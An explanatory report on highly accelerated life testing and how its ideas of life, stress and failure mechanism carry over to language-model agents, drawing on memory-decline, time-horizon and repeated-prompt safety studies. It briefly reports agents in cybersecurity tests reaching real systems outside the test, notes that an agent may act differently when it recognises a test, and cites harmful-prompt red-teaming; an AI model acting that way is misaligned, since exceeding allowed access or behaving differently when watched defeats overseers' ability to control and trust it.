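The engineer Gregg Hobbs began using the name in 1988, according to *Modeling Reliability Growth in Accelerated Stress Testing*, a dissertation from the US Air Force Institute of Technology (Freels, 2013). HALT has no formal standard, but common practice follows a procedure described by McLean, a HALT practitioner, that puts four to eight prototypes through five steps. The last column of the table gives McLean's figures for the share of all discovered failure modes that appears at each step.

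| Step | What the engineers do | Share of failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Cold steps | Lower the temperature in stages | 14% |
| Hot steps | Raise the temperature in stages | 17% |
| Rapid temperature changes | Swing between hot and cold at 60 °C per minute or faster | 4% |
| Vibration steps | Shake the product in all directions, harder at each stage | 45% |
| Combined stress | Apply vibration and rapid temperature changes together | 20% |

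The shares depend partly on the order of the steps. If engineers find and fix a loose connector during the cold step, it can't be counted as a failure in the vibration step.

Electronic Design's *HALT! Time Compression in Progress* gives 5 to 10 °C as a typical size for the cold and hot steps. Engineers monitor the product throughout, and the temperatures at which it stops working properly set the range for the next stage, rapid temperature changes. CALCE's *Explanation of the Stress Tests*, a guide from a University of Maryland research centre, recommends extremes within 5 to 10 °C of those temperatures. The engineering software company Ansys describes five such cycles, with ten minutes at each extreme and a slower rate of change for products that can't withstand the fastest. Ansys also describes vibration steps of 3 to 5 g, a root-mean-square average where g is the acceleration due to gravity.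 Electronics360, a trade publication, mentions levels of up to 50 g. The combined stage comes last because it is the most severe, and CALCE describes it as an attempt to catch defects that the earlier stages missed.

Engineers distinguish two limits. At the operating limit, a product no longer meets its specification but recovers when the stress falls. For example, a circuit board rated for 60 °C might stop responding at 95 °C and work again once it cools. Freels uses "destruct limit" for the stress at which the materials themselves fail, such as when plastic melts or insulation breaks down. If a weak part breaks at a lower stress, he calls that a hard failure.

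After a failure, the engineers look for its root cause, change the design and resume the test at the stress where it stopped. They have to retest because the change may have introduced a new weakness. The same chamber settings do not guarantee the same stress on the product, so GlobalSpec's *The 10 key elements of successful highly accelerated life testing* advises engineers to measure the stress on the product itself. The cycle of testing and fixing ends when the next improvement would require a different material or a structural change that the company can't afford.

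The product then has a wider margin between the conditions it is expected to face and those that stop it working. Freels considers this valuable because nearly every product will at some point leave its expected environment, perhaps in a delivery van or in the hands of a careless owner. *Circuits Assembly*, a trade magazine, describes these safety margins as large but unknown.

Production stress screening uses similar equipment to test units before they are sold and remove those with manufacturing defects. The stress has to be low enough to leave sound units with most of their life. In *Pitfalls to Avoid in HALT and HASS*, Hobbs counts failure to check this among the worst mistakes a company can make.

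### Judging whether a failure could happen in use

A HALT produces a list of failure modes. GlobalSpec says the only real way to fail a HALT is to find no valid failure modes. Red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find ways to make it misbehave, produces a similar list.

Engineers can draw up and act on such a list without a rate law. If a heavy capacitor shakes loose because only its two thin leads hold it to the board, they can glue it down without knowing how many years of ordinary vibration would have broken the leads. They do have to decide whether ordinary vibration or rough shipping could break the leads at all. This decision involves only relevance, one of the five conditions for a life prediction.

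It can still be hard to decide whether a failure seen in testing would also occur in use. Escobar and Meeker advise engineers to study the root cause of each failure carefully, and say that physical or chemical knowledge of the failure mode helps with this judgment. They cite a case from Nelson, the statistician who defended the Arrhenius line for motor insulation. A company made a costly effort to remove a failure mode that high stress had caused but that would never have occurred in use, so customers gained nothing from the fix.

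Hobbs rejected the simplest way to avoid such waste, which is to ignore any failure at a stress far above the product's rating. He told Electronic Design that engineers should consider the failure mode and mechanism but not the type or level of stress, because a HALT can expose a weakness through a different stress than the field would. For example, a poor solder joint that breaks at 30 g on the vibration table might break in a customer's house after years of warming and cooling, even though the house never vibrates that hard.

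Hobbs's advice and Nelson's case are compatible. Hobbs warned against judging a failure by the stress level alone, while Nelson's company fixed a failure that did not occur in service. To avoid both mistakes, an engineer has to know what process broke the product and whether that process or the same weak spot could cause failure at ordinary stress. A HALT therefore requires some knowledge of the failure mechanism, but much less than a life prediction does. Knowing that a joint has too little solder is enough to justify a repair, but estimating the joint's life also requires the exponent in the Coffin-Manson relation.

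An irrelevant failure can ruin the whole estimate in a quantitative test, as it did at first for the light-emitting diodes. In a HALT, it would add one item to the list, and mistakenly fixing it would waste money without affecting the other items.

A short list of weaknesses found by HALT is weak evidence that a product will last. Freels notes that HALT does not specifically address wear-out. Its five usual steps also don't include humidity, so the kind of aluminium corrosion Peck studied would be unlikely to appear unless engineers added a humidity stage and waited long enough.

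### Why the failure times do not give a lifetime

The test schedule largely determines when a unit fails in a HALT, so the failure times that engineers record should not be treated as lifetimes. Suppose a board fails as soon as it reaches 110 °C. If engineers start at 20 °C and raise the temperature by 10 °C every ten minutes, the board will last 90 minutes. If they raise it by only 5 °C each time, an identical board will last three hours.

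Statisticians can correct for the schedule if they know the rate law. Freels describes Nelson's method for step tests, which assumes that a unit's remaining life depends on how much of its life it has used up, and not on which stresses used it up. Under an inverse power law with exponent *n*, an hour at stress *s*₁ uses up as much life as

(*s*₁/*s*₂)^*n* hours at stress *s*₂

An hour at 100 volts is equivalent to 25 minutes at 110 volts if *n* is 9, and to 45 minutes if *n* is 3. The engineer needs to know which exponent applies to the mechanism that broke the unit.

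Freels shows, for a simple test with one stress, that engineers cannot estimate that exponent from the HALT itself. With a Weibull distribution and an inverse power law, each failure mode has three unknown constants: the shape parameter and the two constants of the power law. Estimating them requires at least three failures from the same mode, but in a HALT the engineers fix each weakness after its first failure. Waiting for two more would delay the redesign, which is the purpose of the test.

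Even if an engineer could work out how long the board would have lasted before its capacitor shook loose, that figure would describe the unrepaired design, which the company no longer intends to sell. The final design has different weaknesses, and perhaps no prototype of it has gone through all five steps. Escobar and Meeker consider it difficult, or at least very risky, to predict performance in normal use from such tests, because engineers use the results to change the product.

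In the combined step, the engineer also has to separate the effects of vibration and temperature. A unit that breaks while both are changing gives only one failure time, and the engineer would need to know how life depends on each stress and on their interaction. Testing more units might help, but four to eight prototypes with several different weaknesses give very few failures to compare.

### When every unit survives

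Sandia National Laboratories examined the claim that surviving one very high stress shows a product is reliable, at a time when people there and elsewhere were heavily promoting highly accelerated testing. The argument for the claim assumes that the dominant failure mechanism has been identified, that it gradually uses up the product's margin, and that the higher stress speeds it up.

The first weakness in this argument is the sample size. Suppose that six units go through the test and none fails. If a fraction *p* of all such units would fail, and the six are a random sample, the chance that all six survive is (1 − *p*)^6. To find the largest failure probability that is still compatible with this result at 95 percent confidence, set that chance to 5 percent:

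(1 − *p*)^6 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 0.39

The result is therefore consistent with up to about 39 percent of units failing *at the test stress*. Lowering that limit to 10 percent would require 29 units to survive, and lowering it to 1 percent would require 299.

If more stress never lengthens life, a 39 percent limit on the failure probability at an extreme stress also holds in ordinary use, but only for the same length of time, and the test doesn't establish a lower limit. Six units that survive 100 hours would then show that at most 39 percent fail within 100 hours of use, which is a weak claim. Even the assumption that more stress never lengthens life can be wrong, as it was for the PVDF backsheets in the hot, humid chamber.

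A stronger claim requires an acceleration factor and a life distribution. The table shows what the same result, six survivors after 100 hours, would imply about the first year of continuous use under different assumptions. It uses a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of either 1, for a constant failure rate, or 3, for a product that wears out.

| Assumed acceleration factor | Upper limit on first-year failures, shape 1 | Upper limit on first-year failures, shape 3 |
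|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 35% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 4.3% | 0.03% |

An engineer who assumes an acceleration factor of 1,000 and a shape parameter of 3 could claim 99.97 percent reliability for the first year from a test of six units. With a factor of 10, the same result is consistent with almost every unit failing in that year. Because no unit failed in the test, the data can't help the engineer choose between the acceleration factors or between the shape parameters.

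Edward Thomas, who wrote the Sandia report, objects to the claim on similar grounds. The claim assumes that engineers know how the probability of failure depends on the stress, but they may be quite uncertain about this. Where separate evidence has established the relationship, the prediction rests mainly on that evidence, and the six survivors add only a little.

### The case for estimating field failures from a HALT

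Companies still have good reason to want a failure rate from a HALT, because they often have to set warranty terms before any units are in service and may have run no other test. A laboratory that has put many products through the same five steps, and later learned how often each one failed in the field, might find that products that survived higher stress reliably failed less often. It could then predict the field failure rate of a similar new product without modeling any mechanism. Peck built his humidity formula from pooled results in a broadly similar way.

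Freels describes the most prominent attempt up to 2013, the HALT AFR Calculator, for which Brand and McLean received three patents. It estimates how much a redesign has lengthened a product's life. The user has to know the original design's failure rate in the field and run two rounds of HALT with the same stress limits, one before the redesign and one after. For each stress, the method compares the time to first failure in the two rounds and applies an acceleration factor from a formula such as Arrhenius. It then averages the logarithms of the results across the stresses. Because the user must supply the starting failure rate, the method could suit a company that is improving a product already in service, but not one with an entirely new product.

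Meeker and colleagues list predicting life from a HALT among the major pitfalls of accelerated testing. Freels says their concern was the complexity of the stress profiles, and he objects that they discussed tests with several simultaneous stresses, while simpler single-stress tests are more common. This is a fair objection to that argument, because a laboratory that analyses only the cold, hot and vibration steps does not have to separate the effects of two stresses. But Freels's own analysis, with three unknown constants and one failure per weakness, also applies to single-stress tests, so his objection does not show that a HALT can predict life.

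Chance could also mislead users of the calculator. It assumes that failure times follow exponential distributions, which describe products with a constant failure rate. Under that assumption, two first-failure times from an unchanged product would differ by more than a factor of 39 about one time in 20. Averaging over five separate stress tests would reduce this factor to about 5, so a fix that did nothing could appear to have lengthened life fivefold. Real times in a step test probably vary much less because the schedule largely determines them, in which case the exponential assumption is wrong.

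A large record of matched HALT and field results could overcome these theoretical objections for products like those in the record, but the evidence for the calculator falls short of that. Freels reports that McLean had presented its results to other reliability engineers, but that its method for converting failure times was unpublished, so outsiders could not tell where it should apply. Peck had published his humidity constants, so others could correct them.

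Other methods use a HALT to prepare for a separate measurement that provides the life estimate. General Motors' Calibrated Accelerated Life Testing uses the maximum stress from a HALT to choose the stress levels for testing additional samples. A nine-step method by Bhote and Bhote applies all the stresses together, but gives a life estimate only after customers have used the product for a full year.

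Freels proposes a modified test in which engineers collect failures from several early prototypes before correcting the design, then project how reliable the product will be once they have removed one or more failure modes. In his simulations, the failures usually came from a few similar modes, and a single Weibull distribution described them adequately. This is encouraging for products that resemble the simulated ones, but Freels set the number of failure modes and the distribution of their failure times himself, and an engineer with a new prototype would not know either.

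## What life, stress and mechanism would mean for a language-model agent

Suppose a company uses a language-model agent to answer customers' emails and pay refunds. The agent keeps notes about each customer, and the company wants to leave it running for a year. One day it pays a refund into the wrong account. The misdirected refund is a failure mode, and a reliability engineer would want to know what process produced it, how long such an agent usually runs before it happens, and which condition a tester could raise to make it happen sooner.

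The company first has to decide what counts as a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would count an unauthorised action as a failure even if the customer got the right refund. If the agent noticed that it lacked information and asked a person, they would count that as a success.

### Units of life

Engineers count a washing machine bearing's life in loads. An agent's life could be counted in units such as hours of running, steps, sessions or tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). If the refund agent starts to confuse two customers after 1,000 emails, it lasts 50 days at 20 emails a day and 5 days at 200. But if its password for the payment system expires after 90 days, it will stop working then at either pace. The right unit depends on the mechanism, so one agent may need several units.

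The choice of how to measure exposure can reverse a comparison. Pan and colleagues analyse reports of self-driving cars that left autonomous mode during road tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo reported 224 such events and Zoox 58, but Waymo's cars had driven so much further that their rate per thousand miles was about a seventh of Zoox's. For agents, Pan and colleagues suggest measuring exposure in task-hours or tool calls.

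The best-known measurements of agents use a different unit, the time a person would need for the same work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models software tasks and estimates each model's 50 percent time horizon, the human task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In January 2026 its suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 took people 8 hours or longer. Only 5 took 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing a news report by The Decoder. With so few long tasks, the estimates for the best models are very imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. The estimates are also more sensitive to the choice of analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, the horizons of recent models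 fell by up to 20 percent.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer, although those lengths are estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a claim by The Information that recent models can finish tasks of about a working week. Even if this second-hand claim is right, it describes the size of one job, not how the company's agent will behave after a month of emails.

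Human hours are also an uneven scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly become more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The same number of hours may also represent a different level of difficulty in real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's horizon at 80 percent success on its own research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart. Lee suggests this may be because benchmark tasks are self-contained, while real work depends on other people and its goals shift.

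### What changes while an agent runs

A solder joint fails because its material changes, but a language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, usually stay the same while it is in service. Meanwhile, the agent's context window fills, its notes and files pile up, and someone grants or withdraws permissions. These changes could be the agent's equivalent of wear.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, a benchmark that measures this. It plants facts, such as the user's library membership number, in the first eight sessions of a long series of generated conversations. Later sessions add similar facts about other people, such as the membership number of the user's uncle. At ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50, the agent answers questions from memory and a program checks its answers against a key. The main histories contain about 122,000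 tokens. The experiments cover six scenarios, ten memory systems and six models.

Zhu and colleagues propose four mechanisms and measure each one separately.

| Mechanism | What happens | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | The agent drops a detail when it writes or rewrites its memory | Share of facts missing from memory at session 50 |
| Interference | Similar entries crowd out the right one | Fall in accuracy from session 8 to session 50, among facts still in memory |
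| Revision | A value changes and the agent gives another version | Share of changed values that it answers this way at session 50 |
| Maintenance | Someone alters the system, for example by replacing the model that writes the memory | Extra facts lost compared with an identical run without the replacement |

A wrong membership number is a failure mode, and at least the first three processes can each produce one. To find out where an error arose, Zhu and colleagues replace parts of the memory system, which is about as close as anyone comes to examining a failed solder joint under a microscope. If the agent still answers wrongly, they ask again with a perfect search of its own memory, and then with the relevant passages from the original conversations. An agent that answers correctly only with those passages had failed to store the fact in usable form.

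The next table gives the losses, in percent, for three of the ten memory systems. The first number in each cell is for an older model, GPT-4o mini, and the second for a newer one, GPT-6 Luna.

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the full stored history | 0 / 0 | 37 / 37 | 57 / 54 | 0 / 0 |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 76 / 9 | 17 / 3 | 50 / 6 | −21 / 18 |
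| Repeated consolidation into a short memory | 88 / 97 | 16 / 17 | 19 / 4 | 7 / −1 |

The newer model writes much better notes, but it can't make up for a search that never returns the right passage or a memory that is repeatedly rewritten to fit a tight limit. When the agents had no separate memory and read the whole history, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the planted facts fell from 93 to 8 percent, while GPT-6 Luna's fell only from 100 to 94. Predicting the newer model's decline from the older model's would have been badly wrong, as with Peck's constants after the epoxy changed.

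The failures were also hard to notice. In the search system, the older model rarely answered that it did not know, and increasingly gave another person's value instead. A company that monitored only error messages or refusals would have thought the agent was working well.

These results show that an agent's memory can decline by identifiable processes. They don't yet establish how long an agent would last in service, because the histories are synthetic and Zhu and colleagues leave open whether the same processes build up in the same way over weeks of real use.

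### Three ways in which time can enter

Memory decline is only one reason why an agent that runs longer is more likely to fail at some point. This report proposes distinguishing three ways this can happen: each independent trial may carry a chance of failure, the agent's state may decline cumulatively, or the agent may meet a particular situation that triggers a failure. The refund agent could pay the wrong account in any of these ways.

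Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the agent may occasionally misread an account number that it would normally read correctly. Suppose this happens once in 2,000 emails. At 20 emails a day, the agent makes the mistake about once in 100 days. Like a rare software fault, the mistake doesn't become more likely with use, because each email is an independent trial. A tester could therefore give 20 emails each to 100 fresh copies of the agent and expect one failure in one day.

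Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) applies this idea to METR's earlier results. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human task time, its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is

2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

where *T*₅₀ is its 50 percent time horizon. This is a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 1. The time horizon for 80 percent success should then be 0.32 times the one for 50 percent. METR measured 59 minutes and 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which is within the margin of error. For 99 percent success the task would have to be about 70 times shorter than *T*₅₀, or ten minutes for an agent with a horizon of 12 hours.

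The model is simple and fits the older data about as well as METR's own curve, but Fithian's result counts against it for short tasks. At a constant rate of failure, an agent that finishes 95 percent of 2-minute tasks should finish only 46 percent of 30-minute ones, yet Fithian found almost no increase in difficulty over that range. Human minutes may be the wrong unit for counting trials. In any case, METR compares short tasks with long ones and does not follow an agent as its state deteriorates, so lower success on longer tasks is not evidence of ageing.

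*Accumulated decline.* The refund agent may instead pay the wrong account because its notes now contain a dozen customers with similar names. AgingBench's interference measure captures this kind of failure. Testing many fresh copies would not reveal it. When they could search the full history, both GPT models correctly answered at least 95 percent of the questions about planted facts at session 8, so a thousand agents tested at that age would have looked reliable. By session 50, accuracy had fallen to about 60 percent.

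*A triggering situation.* The agent may also have a fixed misunderstanding. Suppose it pays the old company's account whenever one company has taken over another. Its life ends when the first such customer writes in, even if nothing in the agent has deteriorated. Pan and colleagues cite a more serious example, cybersecurity tests in which agents used available network connections to reach real systems outside the test. An agent without such a connection could run for months without failing in this way, and its record would not show what it does with one.

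If takeovers already occur in the ordinary mix of emails, a tester can sample that mix and treat them as a small chance of failure per email, as Butler and Finelli do for software faults. With more trials, the tester will eventually see one. But a sample from this year can't contain a situation that arises only next year, such as one created by a new refund law.

A tester who has the agent's complete records can often tell whether a failure came from chance, a decline in the agent's state, or the request itself. The tester repeats the failed request many times, both with the agent's current notes and with its notes from the first week. If the agent fails only occasionally with either set, the failure was probably chance. If it fails much more often with the current notes, its state has declined. If it fails nearly every time with either set, the request is the trigger. These causes can overlap,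 because an overfull memory may do harm only when a particular customer writes.

### What a tester could raise

Of the three, only the accumulated decline has a process that a stress could speed up. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the agent's search returns the ten best matches, and that the right customer drops off the list once ten others match better. If one better-matching customer joins each week, the failure arrives after ten weeks. A tester who adds one an hour will see it after ten hours, an acceleration factor of 168. The way the search works justifies this factor, so the tester would not have to guess the rate law from failures.

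A similar threshold appears in AgingBench. The system that searched the full history began to fail when a value had changed so many times that its versions outnumbered the results of one search. A real threshold will be less sharp, partly because AgingBench lets an agent search up to five times per question. The invented customers would also have to resemble the real one about as closely as future customers will. If the tester made them nearly identical, the test would exaggerate the problem.

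For other candidate stresses, even the level is hard to define. The formulas for voltage and humidity use the ratio of the test level to the use level. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers altered images by measured amounts to mislead an image classifier. Ordinary photographs contain no deliberate alteration, so the use level is zero and the ratio in an inverse power law has no meaning. Testers can rank emails by difficulty, but they have no scale on which one email is twice as hard as another, so they can't calculate a ratio either. Task length does have a scale, but Fithian found a curve that is flat in one region and steep elsewhere, so a tester who used only tasks of 2 to 30 minutes would conclude that length hardly matters.

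Pan and colleagues list three ways to accelerate tests of AI systems: running more task cycles, feeding in corrupted or hostile data, and disturbing the environment, for example by making tools fail. The first adds trials at ordinary difficulty, as with the washing machine. The other two are closer to HALT, and Pan and colleagues say these are meant to show how a system degrades and whether its operators can detect and contain the failure.

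One survival analysis covered dialogues in which hostile questioners tried to make a model contradict itself. Life was the number of turns before the first inconsistent answer, and abrupt changes of meaning sharply raised the chance of one. The analysts could predict an inconsistent answer a turn or more ahead. That is useful during a hostile conversation, but estimating how long a model stays consistent when talking to ordinary users would require a formula relating life in hostile conversations to life in ordinary ones.

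### Identical copies and changing versions

A factory's units all differ slightly, and an engineer tests a sample to learn how they vary. Copies of a language model have the same weights, so the tested model can be exactly the one customers receive, which is never true of a solder joint. This makes testing easier in one respect, but it also means that a flaw in the weights is present in every copy. If a test misses the agent's confusion about company takeovers, every customer may be exposed to it.

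Repeated runs can therefore make a test look larger than it is. Suppose a tester runs a model 50 times on each of 20 tasks, and it succeeds in 80 percent of the 1,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be 1.3 percentage points. But if the model always passes 16 of the tasks and always fails the other 4, the test contains only 20 independent observations and the standard error is about 9 points. More runs would measure performance on those 20 tasks more precisely but add little information about new tasks. Zhu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring variation between histories with different planted facts, using 18 histories for each combination of memory system and GPT model. Some of the surrounding conversations recur, so the histories are not fully independent.

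The same problem affects a company that uses one copy to check another. Suppose the refund agent makes an error in 5 percent of difficult cases and the checker misses 5 percent of errors. If their failures were independent, errors would go uncaught in 0.25 percent of those cases. If both copies misunderstand the same cases, the checker may catch none of the errors, and the rate would stay at 5 percent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they warn against multiplying reliabilities without evidence of independence. Knight and Leveson found that failures were not independent even among programs that had been written separately.

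Companies also keep changing their agents, whereas a satellite's components stay the same after launch. According to Pan and colleagues, a claim about reliability applies only to the exact configuration tested, and a company should retest the affected parts after any change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow. If the refund company changes something every month, no configuration will run for the full year that the company wanted to predict.

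An agent can continue to age even when its model is updated often, because its notes usually survive the update. When GPT-6 Luna took over notes that GPT-4o mini had been managing, it preserved 21 percentage points more of the stored facts than the older model would have. The reverse change lost a further 18 points. But a newer model does not always preserve notes better. Among memories that repeatedly consolidate themselves, those that passed from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the newer Haiku 5.5 at session 30 lost 64 points more than those that stayed with the older model. A company could therefore damage its agent by installing a new model, even if thorough tests of both models had shown the new one to be better.

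### The five conditions for an agent

A life prediction requires *relevance*, meaning that the failures in a test are ones that also occur in service. The way testers ask can affect which failures they see. Agents used a remembered fact correctly less often when Zhu and colleagues replaced a direct question, such as who the user's nutritionist is, with a request to draft an email to that person. The agent must also behave in the test as it would in service, which it may not do if it recognises that it is being tested. Agent testers also have little equivalent to the products that customers return to manufacturers. Pan and colleagues know of no public record that lists agents' failures in service together with how much the agents had been used.

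*Completeness* would require a list of every process that could end the agent's useful life. Zhu and colleagues' four mechanisms all concern memory, so they don't cover an agent that misuses a permission it has held since the first day. The list also couldn't include a triggering situation that nobody has imagined.

A *justified rate law* is easiest to imagine for parts that people designed, such as the search in the refund example. It is much harder to imagine where the model selects what to keep, because nobody wrote the selection rule. Research on models' internals might eventually provide a justified rate law for these cases.

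*Pure rescaling* would rule out some convenient shortcuts. Suppose a tester packs 50 sessions of conversation into 5 long ones, and the agent rewrites its memory at the end of each session. The same number of similar names accumulates, but the agent rewrites its memory only 5 times instead of 50. If a fact has a 99 percent chance of surviving each rewrite, it has a 95 percent chance of surviving the test and a 61 percent chance of surviving the original 50 sessions. The test would reproduce all the interference from similar names but leave out most of the compression from rewriting.

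To meet the *same population* condition, the tester would have to use the model, prompt, tools and memory system that the company will run, with notes like those its agent will have accumulated by then. The company would also have to keep that configuration unchanged for as long as it relies on the prediction, or show that any change does not affect the ageing process.

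## Tests that estimate failure rates of language models

Several published methods borrow from accelerated testing to estimate how often a language model or agent will fail. None of them provides an acceleration factor for converting test results into a failure rate in ordinary use, and the more useful ones don't need one.

### Asking the same question a hundred times

Safety benchmarks usually ask a model each question one to three times. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) asked the same question up to 100 times and counted the bad answers. The main comparison covered four models and about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark of requests in risk categories such as fraud, weapons and privacy violations. A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*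 (Broadwater, 2026), gives the number of prompts as about 225, but five prompts from each of 18 categories make 90.

The stress in this method is sampling temperature, a setting that controls randomness and has nothing to do with heat. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a score *z*, and the software picks a token with a probability proportional to

exp(*z*/*T*)

At a temperature *T* of 1, the software samples each token using the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens more strongly, and at 0 the software always picks the top one. Temperature raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/*T*, so if the odds of opening with a refusal are 9 to 1 at temperature 1, they are 81 to 1 at 0.5. This rule does not carry over to whole answers, because an answer contains hundreds of tokens and whether it counts as a failure depends on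 all of them together.

Broadwater first calibrated the method on Gemma 3N E4B, a small open model from Google. The model failed in 5.5 percent of answers at temperature 0, 6.8 percent at 0.7 and 7.6 percent at 1. If each answer has the same independent chance of failure, and the model's life is the number of answers until the first failure, the acceleration factor is the ratio of the failure rates, 7.6/5.5 or about 1.4. A tester would wait an average of 13 answers for a failure at temperature 1, compared with 18 at temperature 0.

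In the main comparison, the failure rates of three models barely changed between temperatures 0 and 0.8. The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, had a failure rate of about 8 percent at temperature 0 and 3 percent at 0.8. Its acceleration factor is about 0.4, so the supposed stress made failures rarer.

The failure rate can drop like this because random sampling can replace a bad answer with a refusal as well as a refusal with a bad answer. Suppose that a model refuses 92 of 100 harmful requests at either temperature, and that at temperature 1 it has a 60 percent chance of giving a bad answer to each of the other 8 and a 40 percent chance of refusing. At temperature 0 it gives the more probable response, so it answers all 8 badly. At temperature 1 it answers 4.8 of them badly on average. If the two probabilities were reversed, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 would increase the failure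 rate from 0 to 3.2 percent. The effect of temperature therefore depends on the mixture of prompts, and a factor measured on one set is of little use for predicting the effect on another.

Temperature 0 is also an odd choice for the use level. Benchmarks often use it, but Broadwater capped the comparison at 0.8 because that is closer to common deployment settings. The higher temperature may therefore be the use condition, and temperature 0 the artificial one. A use level of zero also rules out an Arrhenius-type formula and, as with the altered photographs, an inverse power law.

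Broadwater describes the testing as accelerated because it gathers evidence of the models' unreliability faster, "not because it assumes temporal wear-out."

### What the failure counts contain

The failure rates combine different kinds of bad answer. This table gives Broadwater's breakdown for two models at temperature 0, in percent of answers.

| | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 1.26 | 5.36 |
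| No explicit refusal | 0.46 | 14.14 |
| Gibberish | 6.10 | 0.00 |
| All failures | 7.82 | 19.50 |

At temperature 0, more than three quarters of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish, a label that includes repetitive nonsense and some cut-off text. A model that always chooses the most likely token can get stuck in a loop, so a little randomness may have prevented many of these failures without making the model any safer. This explanation is a guess, because the breakdown by label covers only temperature 0. Gemma fails 2.5, 4 or 11 times as often as GPT-OSS, depending on which labels count as failures.

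Gemma's rate is also 3.5 times its 5.5 percent rate in calibration at the same temperature. The prompts were different, although both sets came from the same kinds of risk category. The choice of prompts therefore affected the rate far more than varying the temperature across its full range.

A judge model, GPT-4o mini, labelled every answer. Broadwater checked 100 labels by hand but does not report how many were wrong. Even if all 100 were right, the judge's error rate could be as high as 3 percent at 95 percent confidence, more than twice GPT-OSS's rate of harmful answers. The judge's errors would matter even more for rarer failures. Broadwater puts the cost of 50 samples of each of 225 prompts at about $0.95 per model, including the judge. At that price, ten million answers would cost about $840, which many companies could afford, but a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in a thousand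 would add about 10,000 false failures.

Broadwater argues that asking each question only a few times hides failures, and notes that Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 on the same prompts with three samples each. More samples reveal prompts that fail only occasionally, but they do not change the expected average score. The benchmark gives half a point for an answer without an explicit refusal, so the shares in the table correspond to a score of about 0.88. The gap between the two scores is too large to be chance, so something besides the number of samples probably differed, perhaps how the judge applied the labels.

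At a fixed temperature, repeated sampling is a reasonable way to measure how often a model fails on a known set of prompts. It adds trials under unchanged conditions, as the washing machine test does, so it needs no rate law. Changing the temperature requires a rate law, and rescaling alone is not enough because the mix of failure types varied with temperature in the calibration runs. The method is incomplete in either case. Broadwater says it does not model long-term drift, correlated failures or an agent's memory.

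The remaining conditions, relevance and same population, depend on the prompts. Broadwater multiplies Gemma's failure rate by the number of queries to estimate about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries. This estimate holds for queries like those in the benchmark. If only one query in a thousand were like that, the same model would produce about 20 such failures per 100,000 queries.

### Three kinds of acceleration for AI systems

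A test of single answers covers only part of what an agent like the refund company's does. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) described, for whole systems, the three kinds of acceleration that Pan and colleagues later applied to agents.

*Use-rate acceleration* means running more task cycles in the same time, such as driving a self-driving car 200 miles a day instead of 20. *Input-data acceleration* means using harder inputs, such as photographs of identical twins for a face recognition system. *Environment acceleration* means testing in harsher surroundings, such as bad weather for a car.

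Hong and colleagues leave out accelerated ageing because software usually does not age, though agents with growing memories now look like an exception. They say the key step, modelling the acceleration factor and linking the results to normal use, remains to be done. The later examples mostly omit it too.

In one of those examples, as summarised by Pan and colleagues, Faddi's group trained a neural network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used two attack methods to alter its inputs by measured amounts, then retrained it and counted its errors during retraining. They fitted these counts with a software reliability growth model, a curve that describes how fast testers find defects as they repair a program. The curve fitted better when it included the strength and mixture of the attacks and the learning rate, which sets how much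 each training step changes the network.

This helps judge whether retraining makes the classifier more robust. However, the experiment counts only misclassified images from a stated family of attacks within a stated range of strengths as failures. The fitted curve has no term for unattacked photographs, so it cannot estimate how often the classifier errs on them.

### Counting events instead of scaling stress

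Hong and colleagues also give a formula that offers a way around the missing acceleration factor. They treat failures as the result of disruptive events, such as bad data or an unfamiliar situation, some of which the system survives. In simplified form,

failure rate = sum over all kinds of event of (how often the event occurs) × (chance that it causes a failure)

A stress test can estimate the probability that an event causes a failure by producing many such events, and service records can supply the rate at which they occur in use. The tester makes events more frequent but not more severe, so the calculation doesn't need a law relating severity to failure.

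*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) estimates how often agents fail at 20 tasks in scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping. A program checks whether each task ended in the right state. Gupta reworded the instructions to different degrees and made tools fail, for example by letting a request time out or return only part of the data.

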